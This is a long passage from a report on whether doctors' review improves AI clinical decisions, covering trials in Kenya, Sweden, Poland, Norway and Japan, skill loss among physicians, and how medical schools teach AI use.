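Medical Economics also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. This is a weaker result than finding that doctors make the AI's decisions worse, because a team that only matches the AI wastes the doctor's time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

### The argument for removing the doctor

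In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla used these results to argue against supervision in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI's advantage to grow as it improves and doctors lose skills through relying on it. Because adding a person tends to worsen results once the AI is consistently better, they conclude that a doctor in or on the loop is likely to make care worse. They think AI could be ready to do some of this work autonomously by 2030.

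The Khoslas have a financial stake in the outcome, including Vinod Khosla's investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, the online clinic that his son Neal runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Emanuel had for years told Vinod Khosla that doctors' work was too complex to automate. The financial interests are a reason to check how the four chose their evidence, but these interests don't make the arithmetic wrong.

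They treat the evidence unevenly. According to epocrates, they dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which had found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the diagnosis trial's result of 92% against 76%, part of their main evidence, also came from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They do acknowledge that nearly all of the data come from simulated cases.

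They also make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. This fits their broader argument, which depends on how accurate the AI is at a particular task. Nobody can therefore settle the question for medicine as a whole, and a hospital could reasonably drop review for one task and keep it for another, even with the same AI.

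### Replies to the essay

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, gave the least persuasive reply. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes him asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor's review would improve the LLM's decisions. His objection to the studies is stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he criticized many of them as unblinded simulations and said that some don't support the essay's conclusion.

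Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it receives a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he questions where those facts will come from, because patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which LLMs did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case to them than when the models received a written vignette.

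Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's illness from a written account. One person described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache, which a real patient might not have done. This criticism is fair, though real patients also leave things out, especially when they are confused or embarrassed.

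Zeltzer studied 461 online visits with real patients. An AI first questioned each patient and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. Reviewers rated the doctors' recommendations lower than the AI's. Because the patients were real, the study is more relevant than one based on vignettes. But the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the ratings don't show which patients recovered.

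In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician at the same university, questions the use of such ratings at all. He points to decades of attempts to improve hospitals through process measures, only some of which were associated with better health. He argues that most studies in which AI beats doctors also measure steps in care, such as choosing the right test, and that only patient outcomes can show which kind of care is better.

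Ranji's point weakens the cases for removing doctors and for keeping them equally. If Ranji is right, a higher or lower score after a doctor's edits doesn't prove that patients do better or worse. The question remains open, and most hospitals currently keep the doctor.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad described physicians' reaction to the essay as fierce, but wrote that it was entirely possible for a doctor with AI to do worse than AI alone.

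### When the AI checks the clinician

Ranji's example was a trial in Kenya that reversed the usual roles, with the clinician making each decision and an LLM looking for mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers provide most of the care there. They have a three-year diploma and often can't consult a senior doctor.

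The software, AI Consult, ran GPT-4o in the background as the clinical officer filled in the record. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the officer had to read before going on. The officer could then ignore the advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

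An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinical officers who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the estimate slightly favored the AI group. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

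Many of these patients had infections that get better by themselves, so better decisions could make little visible difference within two weeks. Penda also had regular audits and fairly high standards already. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that researchers might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays. Its senior author, Bilal Mateen, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering."

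An earlier study at Penda had seemed more positive. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which covered 39,849 visits, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several members of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, and others worked at Penda.

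The two studies don't really conflict, since both found better process measures and no clear change in patient outcomes. In the earlier one, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said later that they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that independent doctors found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool, while treatment failed in only 2% of patients in the later trial. Most of the errors must therefore have had no effect that either study could detect. The independent doctors also judged written records, and a tool that improves the record can make the care look better than it was.

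The trial has no group treated by AI alone, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better without the clinical officers. But the experts did examine how the officers responded to 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' choice justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

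Even if the officers rejected every neutral or unsafe piece of advice, at least 150 of their 232 rejections were of good advice, so they overturned far more good advice than bad. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test or an equally good plan of their own. But these figures from real clinics look much more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

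The arithmetic also explains why an AI can be useful as a reviewer even when a review of its own decisions would help little. To improve on clinicians who are right about two-thirds of the time, a reviewer only has to be more than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

### Mammography screening

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from radiology, the field that Emanuel and the others set apart. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest. The radiologists could see the score and the places the AI had marked as suspicious.

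Screening with AI found 338 cancers and standard screening found 262, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Some small cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't automatically good. The results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 therefore included interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

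A radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI doesn't show what AI would achieve alone. The radiologists were as susceptible to automation bias as those in Dratsch's experiment, but the trial assigned a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Much of the saved work came from having one radiologist instead of two read each of the thousands of mammograms that were almost certainly normal.

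### Designs that make review more useful

The same idea works outside radiology if the AI, or some other check, can pick out the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. If a flag marks 200 of the 1,000 invented cases, and those 200 contain 70 of the 100 errors, the AI is right in only 65% of the flagged cases. The ratio the doctor needs then falls from 9 to just under 2. Even the doctor who overturns 10% of right answers now helps by reviewing only these cases, correcting 35 errors and spoiling 13 right answers. That leaves 922 right answers, compared with 860 when the same doctor reviewed every case.

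But nobody sees the 30 unflagged errors. If those include the most dangerous ones, reviewing only the flagged cases could be worse than it looks. LLMs also tend to be overconfident, so their own statements of doubt are a poor way to choose which cases to flag. A better start would be a separate program that checks doses, allergies and kidney function, along with a rule that any decision where a mistake could kill the patient goes to a doctor.

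Penda's developers found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the software raised too many, and at one stage acknowledging a red alert could trigger another one. When advice arrived as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so the developers moved the check to when the clinician finished each part of the record.

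Doctors could also commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of this with 70 clinicians. A customized GPT-4 listed where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. Clinicians who answered first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those with ordinary resources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. The comparison seems to have helped, but the order made no clear difference, and neither group did better than the AI alone.

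An independent answer is useful mainly for finding disagreements and is a poor way to settle them. If the doctor is right in 75% of cases, the AI in 90%, and their errors are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases only the doctor will be right 75 times and only the AI will be right 225 times. A doctor who always prefers their own answer will be wrong in three-quarters of these 300 disagreements. It would be better to treat each disagreement as a reason to look again, ask a colleague or order a test.

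Citations that a doctor can check should raise c without raising f much, because the doctor rejects an answer only after finding that the source doesn't support it. Abdulnour used OpenEvidence this way. But checking citations takes time and works only for what the AI has written down. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions, which have no citations to check. A checklist of diagnoses to exclude and tests to consider would help more with those.

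A second AI can act as a critic, as one of the roles in MAI-DxO does. Suppose the critic objects to half of the 100 wrong answers and 3% of the 900 right ones. The doctor then reads 77 cases, 50 of them wrong. If the doctor again corrects half of the errors and overturns 10% of the right answers, the number of right answers comes to 922 again, but the doctor has read fewer than half as many cases as with the flag. These figures assume that the critic can catch errors that the first AI misses. Two copies of one model, or two models that learned from much the same text, will often make the same mistake, and the critic then won't object to it.

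Google has tested a design in which a doctor reviews the AI's work before the patient receives any advice. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version of AMIE called g-AMIE questioned the patient but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It wrote a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor then reviewed all of this.

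The researchers compared g-AMIE with a group of primary care doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all doing the same job under the same rules in 60 simulated scenarios. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms it should have covered, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the human groups. Raters also preferred its notes, messages and decisions after a doctor had reviewed them. Since a doctor reviewed the work of all three groups, the comparison shows that g-AMIE prepared cases well, but not how much the reviewer added. Doctors may also find it easier to spot a gap in a finished summary than to run a chatbot and judge its answers at the same time, as they had to in the early GPT-4 trials.

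Whichever design a hospital chooses, it needs to measure c and f for its own doctors. It can log every override and later check which answer was right. Measurement gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right 97% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only 30 errors, and an estimate that doctors catch half of them could be off by 18 percentage points either way. Hospitals could collect data faster by planting false recommendations in the review queue and stopping them before they reach a patient, as airports do when they test screeners with images of weapons.

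Planted errors can measure whether doctors catch mistakes, but not what happens to patients when a doctor overrules the AI. The patient receives only one of the two treatments, so nobody sees how the other would have turned out. When both options are reasonable, a hospital could, with the patient's consent, choose between them at random. After a few thousand such cases, it would know which kinds of decisions its doctors should have the final say on.

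## Do doctors lose skills, or never gain them, when AI does the work?

Relying on an AI may change how well a doctor catches its errors, though the arithmetic of review holds that ability constant. Grover, in *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*, credits Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with naming three ways this could happen. *Deskilling* means losing a skill through disuse. An experienced doctor who relies on software to spot growths in the bowel may miss more of them when it is off. *Never-skilling* means never acquiring the skill, as when a resident who has always received a finished differential diagnosis can't write one. *Mis-skilling* means learning the AI's errors as correct practice. If an LLM keeps recommending iron tablets for older men with anemia and leaving out the examination for bowel cancer, a resident may come to think that tablets are all these patients need.

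Most direct measurements concern deskilling, the loss of skills doctors already have, and come from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

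### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that, in late 2021, introduced AI software that marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others because the centers were in a separate trial, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

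The researchers skipped the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. They then compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

These doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they had AI and in 22.4% afterwards, on days without it, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Rates fell at all four centers, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the result pointed to "a genuine change in behavior."

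But anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the centers take more patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Among those examined without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients over 60. The researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, so age could still explain part of the drop. However, the second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

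Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurries finds fewer adenomas, regardless of any effect the software has had on their skills.

Even when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. This is surprising because, in a randomized trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the rate from 28.4% to around 34%. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors' skills may not have changed much. Another, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already got worse at working without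 it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

Even if the drop is real, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. A lapse in attention seems more likely to me than a loss of knowledge, and the researchers' explanation is similar: doctors who rely on the software may become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to mark something might recover quickly once it is gone, but patients examined in the meantime would be worse off.

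The researchers later became more cautious, calling their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and to other critics.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue. The other study used a different measure, so the percentages in the table can't be compared directly between the two.

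| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards also looks higher than before, but the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few of the final colonoscopies. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the difference almost disappeared. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed at any stage. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of a lasting gain or loss of skill.

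This conflicts with the Polish result less than it seems to. The Norwegian figures come from only six experienced doctors, so they are still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI by the final measurements, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the AI is removed.

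A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of the examination rooms at one center and followed its doctors for three years. As in Poland, the doctors did some examinations without AI while the center used it for others. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and the doctors who started with higher rates improved. The study left out novices, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favorable editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. Improvement from three years of ordinary practice could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

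One result shows a drop and two show none, all in the same procedure. I think a large, permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely, but a temporary one while they are using AI is quite possible.

Most evidence from other specialties measures how doctors perform while using AI, not whether they lose skills or fail to gain them. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, found that senior radiology residents detected 64.1% of cancers with AI and 55.4% without it. It does not show what they would detect without AI after a year of using it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a more relevant mammography experiment, in which readers did worse when they expected AI support.

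The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its discussion of clinical reasoning mainly on nine studies of AI and diagnosis. Only the Polish colonoscopy study measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, and the review treats it as an early signal. Finding polyps is mainly a visual task, so the study provides little evidence about whether doctors would get worse at questioning a patient or ranking possible diagnoses. A similar study of LLMs would have doctors diagnose cases unaided before and after a year of routine use.

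### Why residents are a separate problem

An experienced doctor who gets out of practice can probably relearn a skill faster than a resident who never had it can learn it. Never-skilling is also harder to measure than skill loss, because the resident has no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers need to compare residents who trained with AI to residents who trained without it, and the second group will become harder to find as hospitals adopt AI.

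Residents learn largely by doing routine work that hospitals need done. Grover, a gastroenterologist who trained in Toronto, calls this the service-education bargain, in which trainees provide labor in exchange for an education. As an intern in 2002, he worked under Peter Singer, who left the work to the interns and took over only when someone was about to make a serious mistake.

Grover argues that AI can already do this work as well as a first-year resident, though much of his evidence comes from exams and written cases, which are very different from working a night on a ward. But AI could disrupt the bargain without replacing residents entirely. Drafting notes and summarizing records are among the easiest tasks to hand over, and Grover thinks doctors do much of their thinking while writing the note.

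Routine work also gives doctors past patients to compare with new ones. Abdulnour doubted his patient's streptococcus test because he remembered the earlier admission. A resident who has personally admitted 200 people with pneumonia is more likely to notice when the next patient doesn't fit the pattern than a resident who has approved 200 summaries.

The hospital has little financial reason to protect this experience. It saves money as soon as AI takes over the notes, but the consequences of training a doctor poorly appear years later, often at another hospital.

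There is little direct evidence on trainees, but it is fairly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, though more than a third of the times were missing.

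The total of 6,000 patients makes this study look stronger than it is. The study did not randomly assign doctors to their training, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%. If trainees' true rates typically varied by 5 percentage points around the average, two random groups of three would differ by at least 5 points about a fifth of the time, even if AI had no effect on learning. Across these studies, ten early-career doctors used AI and then worked without it, including the seven less experienced doctors in Norway.

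The more worrying experiment, which Grover describes, took place outside medicine. Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students and gave some of them AI. Those with unrestricted access did 48% better on practice problems, but 17% worse than the comparison group once the AI was gone. Having the AI give hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm.

These results may differ because the students and the doctors did different amounts of the work. The polyp software marks part of the screen, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, expose the bowel lining and decide whether the mark is right. When a chatbot solves a math problem, the student only has to copy the answer. An AI that writes a complete diagnosis and plan is more like the chatbot. Still, two Israeli gastroenterologists, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, warned in the same correspondence that even the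 polyp software could teach trainees to look for its marks instead of polyps.

Mis-skilling has even less direct evidence behind it. Radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment made errors when they accepted the AI's wrong suggestions, but nobody tested whether they repeated those errors later without the AI, which is what mis-skilling would mean.

### Skills that doctors can afford to lose

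Some lost skills may not matter. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls the spread of laparoscopic surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts using a camera. He worried that younger surgeons wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But 15 or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to, because they can handle many complications without open surgery.

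He overstates this a little. Surgeons still switch to open surgery in a small share of laparoscopic gallbladder operations, usually because scarring hides the anatomy or they can't control bleeding. These tend to be the hardest cases, so a surgeon who seldom opens an abdomen may have to do it when it is most difficult.

Even so, it was fairly safe to let the open technique become rarer. Laparoscopic equipment is nearly always available for a planned operation. Surgeons usually notice serious bleeding because they can see it on the screen. If they can't stop it through the small cuts, a colleague with more experience of open surgery may be able to help. Without that colleague, the loss of open surgical skills would be much more dangerous.

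Counting blood cells under a microscope is an even better example, because a doctor who has never done it loses very little. Machines now do most of the counting, laboratories regularly test them with samples whose counts are known, and a technician can recount a suspicious result by hand.

Finding polyps is different because nobody notices most failures. A patient with a missed adenoma goes home with a normal report. If the adenoma becomes cancer, that may happen years later, when the patient has another doctor. A second colonoscopy could find the adenoma in time, but the normal report gives no reason to do one soon.

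LLMs that suggest diagnoses have the same problem. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, including many in hospitals. Doctors can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working again, but they can't delay diagnosing a patient with chest pain. Eric Poon of Duke Health said at Newsweek's AI Health Summit that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," and asked which skills doctors need to retain.

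In a letter, van de Sande and colleagues make a more careful version of Chehade's argument. They expect doctors to practice a task less once a tool does it reliably, and to focus more on other tasks. In colonoscopy, a doctor might put less effort into scanning each image and more into exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, so they recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

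### How pilots keep flying by hand

Aviation has had this problem for longer. In *Flying the needles* (2016), which the Polish researchers cite in their reply, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. If the same is true of colonoscopy, 28 years of experience may offer less protection against losing skills than it seems to.

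The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 showed how serious the loss can be. When ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected. The pilots knew this immediately, but they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

US rules now require airline pilots to practice in a simulator how to recover from stalls and fly manually with unreliable speed readings. Pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and the Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

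Medicine could copy much of this, but practice on real patients can do harm that hand-flying on a clear day usually doesn't. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If that is right, every 100 colonoscopies done without AI for practice would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas, mostly small ones. Simulators avoid this harm, but a doctor who knows that a simulated bowel contains polyps may look harder than usual.

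Another difference is that an autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, so the pilot knows when to take over. An AI that misses a cancer or writes a wrong diagnosis usually gives no warning, so the doctor has to notice the error before any manual skill can help.

### Losing the skill needed to supervise

In colonoscopy, a doctor catches polyps the AI misses by finding them without its help, so if relying on AI weakens that skill, it also weakens the supervision. In other work, checking is easier to separate from doing the task, as when Abdulnour checked OpenEvidence's references. But to notice that the AI has left out a test, a doctor has to think of that test independently, and a doctor who always starts from the AI's plan gets little practice at that.

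Supervisors get even less practice at catching errors as AI improves. A resident who reviews 1,000 decisions a year from an AI that is right 97% of the time will see a wrong one only about every 12 days. Unless someone later identifies these errors, the resident may not learn from them.

A hospital may not notice the decline either. The Polish researchers could look for one only because the software was off on some days. If AI keeps the overall detection rate steady, a hospital that never switches it off cannot see that its doctors are getting worse. This is why van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI.

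Most participants in the trials of doctors working with AI learned medicine before these tools were common, so the trials don't show whether doctors who train with AI will gain the same skills. The radiologists in MASAI, for example, already knew how to read mammograms without AI. Many of today's first-year residents will be attending physicians by the early 2030s, and they may be much worse at catching AI's errors if they never had to do the work themselves.

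## How should doctors be trained to work with AI that is often better than they are?

Medical training has mostly taught doctors to find the right answer themselves. A doctor who supervises an AI must also judge the AI's answers, which are usually right. Educators broadly agree that students should learn to do this, but they disagree about when to start, what schools should drop to make room, and how much every doctor needs to know about the software.

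### What schools and regulators require

WBUR reports that Stanford's medical school requires all its medical and physician assistant students to take a curriculum on AI. It begins with how LLMs work, how developers train them and how they differ from an internet search. Lloyd Minor, the dean, said the tools were already in use and adding value, so students needed to learn how to get good information from them and where they go wrong. The school updates the material constantly because some tools may be new to the hospital.

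It is hard to tell how many other schools do this. *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that 77% of US and Canadian medical schools had AI in their curricula in 2024, up from 53% in 2023. Yet WBUR cites a study in which only 14% of US medical schools had developed a generative AI curriculum by 2024. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) found that, of the 25 US medical schools with the most National Institutes of Health funding, two had made AI part of the core curriculum by May 2026 and two were running pilots.

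The counts differ partly because one lecture or an elective can be enough for a school to count as including AI in its curriculum. George Washington University, for example, introduced an elective on AI in healthcare, according to the AAMC's *Medical schools move from worrying about AI to teaching it*. Raka and colleagues also relied on what schools had made public, so they may have missed some courses. Even so, much of the AI teaching behind the 77% figure is probably brief or optional.

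National bodies mostly issue recommendations. The AAMC's *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* describes its new national competencies as a framework for the skills learners need to use AI safely. The project covers the use, evaluation, ethics and law of AI for students, residents and practicing doctors. The AAMC can't make a school adopt the competencies, but they become binding if the school requires them or an accrediting body writes them into its standards. In the United States, separate bodies accredit medical schools and residency programs.

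General accreditation rules can also cover AI without naming it. Raka and colleagues describe a pilot in which 48 internal medicine residents produced nearly 1,000 notes with AI over six months. The pilot's team proposed seven safeguards and tied each to the residency accreditor's existing core competencies.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has adopted a policy on AI literacy that commits the AMA to seeking funding and teacher training. MedBiquitous' *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), from an international committee that the AAMC organizes, makes recommendations in 12 areas. Schools don't have to follow either the policy or the framework.

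In India, the National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences has launched programs that teach postgraduate trainees to evaluate AI tools as well as use them, according to Deccan Herald's *Eduverse India*. Topics include how to check whether a diagnostic model built on data from Western patients is accurate for Indian ones. The launch doesn't mean that every trainee must take the programs. Deccan Herald also cites a 2025 review in which 91.2% of Indian medical students had never had formal AI training.

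The European Union's AI Act will require hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule doesn't apply to medical schools, and the Act doesn't set a syllabus for doctors, so hospitals will have to work out what training is enough.

### Supervising a resident who has used AI

Abdulnour and colleagues, in their 2025 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, propose DEFT-AI, a method for teachers whose students and residents use AI. It is named after its four stages of diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. It applies when a learner relies on a computer's judgment but can't trace how the computer reached it. Accepting such a judgment takes a leap of faith, so the learner should examine it first. HealthManagement's summary, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*,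 gives the teacher's questions for each stage.

Suppose a resident presents a 61-year-old woman with three days of cough, a slight fever and sharp pain when she breathes in. Her heart rate is 112, and an X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of one lung. The resident typed these findings into an LLM, which ranked pneumonia first, and now wants to start antibiotics.

In the diagnosis stage, the teacher asks how the resident put the findings together and what she thought before she opened the LLM. The teacher then asks which tool she used, exactly what she typed, whether she tested the answer with further questions, and whether the LLM's list replaced her own or added to it. The resident says she already suspected pneumonia and asked the LLM to confirm it. She had also noticed that the patient's left calf was swollen and tender, but she left it out because the patient blamed an old knee injury.

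The resident made the mistakes of asking the tool a leading question and leaving out a finding. LLM answers tend to agree with leading questions, and the tool couldn't use a finding it wasn't given.

In the evidence stage, the teacher asks for the evidence for and against pneumonia. The cough, fever and shadow all fit, but a blood clot in the lung can cause all three, as well as the sharp pain. The calf suggests a clot in the leg, part of which may have traveled to the lung. The teacher asks for evidence that doesn't come from the LLM, so the resident calculates the Wells score, a standard way to estimate the risk of a clot in the lung. The calf adds 3 points and a heart rate above 100 adds 1.5. The total is 4.5, and guidelines recommend a CT scan of the arteries in the lungs for scores above 4. The teacher also asks what the resident knows about the LLM's limitations and what evidence supports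 using it for this purpose.

In the feedback stage, the resident reflects first, saying she settled on pneumonia too early and used the LLM to reassure herself. The teacher agrees and adds that she examined the legs well but discounted what she found because of the patient's explanation.

The teaching stage covers both the medicine and how to use the LLM. The teacher explains when to suspect a clot and asks the resident to write her own differential diagnosis for each of the next five breathless patients before she consults the LLM. The resident can then enter every abnormal finding and ask the LLM which dangerous conditions she has missed.

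Abdulnour and colleagues also want learners to choose how closely to work with an AI. A "centaur" gives some tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task, repeatedly refining its output. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend the centaur style for risky or uncertain work and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk work. The resident should therefore decide for herself whether the woman needs a scan, but could use the LLM to draft and revise a letter to the woman's employer.

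DEFT-AI is a proposal in a review article, not the result of a trial. It depends heavily on the teacher. This conversation worked because the teacher asked about what the resident had left out and knew what a swollen calf could mean. A teacher who checked only the LLM's reasoning would have found little wrong with it.

The same conversation would be worth having if the LLM had been right. If teachers question only the answers that look wrong, residents may learn that examining an AI's answer means overruling it, and overruling an AI that is usually right can do more harm than good. Abdulnour and colleagues count ignoring correct advice as a failure, so a good DEFT-AI conversation will often end with the resident accepting the answer for better reasons.

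*Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes a quicker exercise, in which learners use the history and examination to justify keeping or removing each condition on an AI's list. This makes them think about every item, but it wouldn't have helped with the woman's clot if the AI hadn't listed it. The paper also suggests that supervisors periodically read learners' exchanges with the AI, which would reveal habits a resident may not think to mention, such as asking leading questions.

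Many teachers will also have to learn this. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* is a teaching resource on the method, and AAMC's *CGEA Artificial Intelligence Framework for Educators* describes a separate set of AI skills for medical educators.

### When should students start using AI?

Robert Wachter of UCSF wants students to learn basic skills unaided before AI helps with them. In AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, he says they should learn to write a note before using an AI scribe, which drafts the note from a recording of the visit, and to make a differential diagnosis before an AI offers them one. Typing his own notes sometimes reminded Wachter of a question he had forgotten to ask. He thinks professionals have to be decent at a task without AI to do it well with AI.

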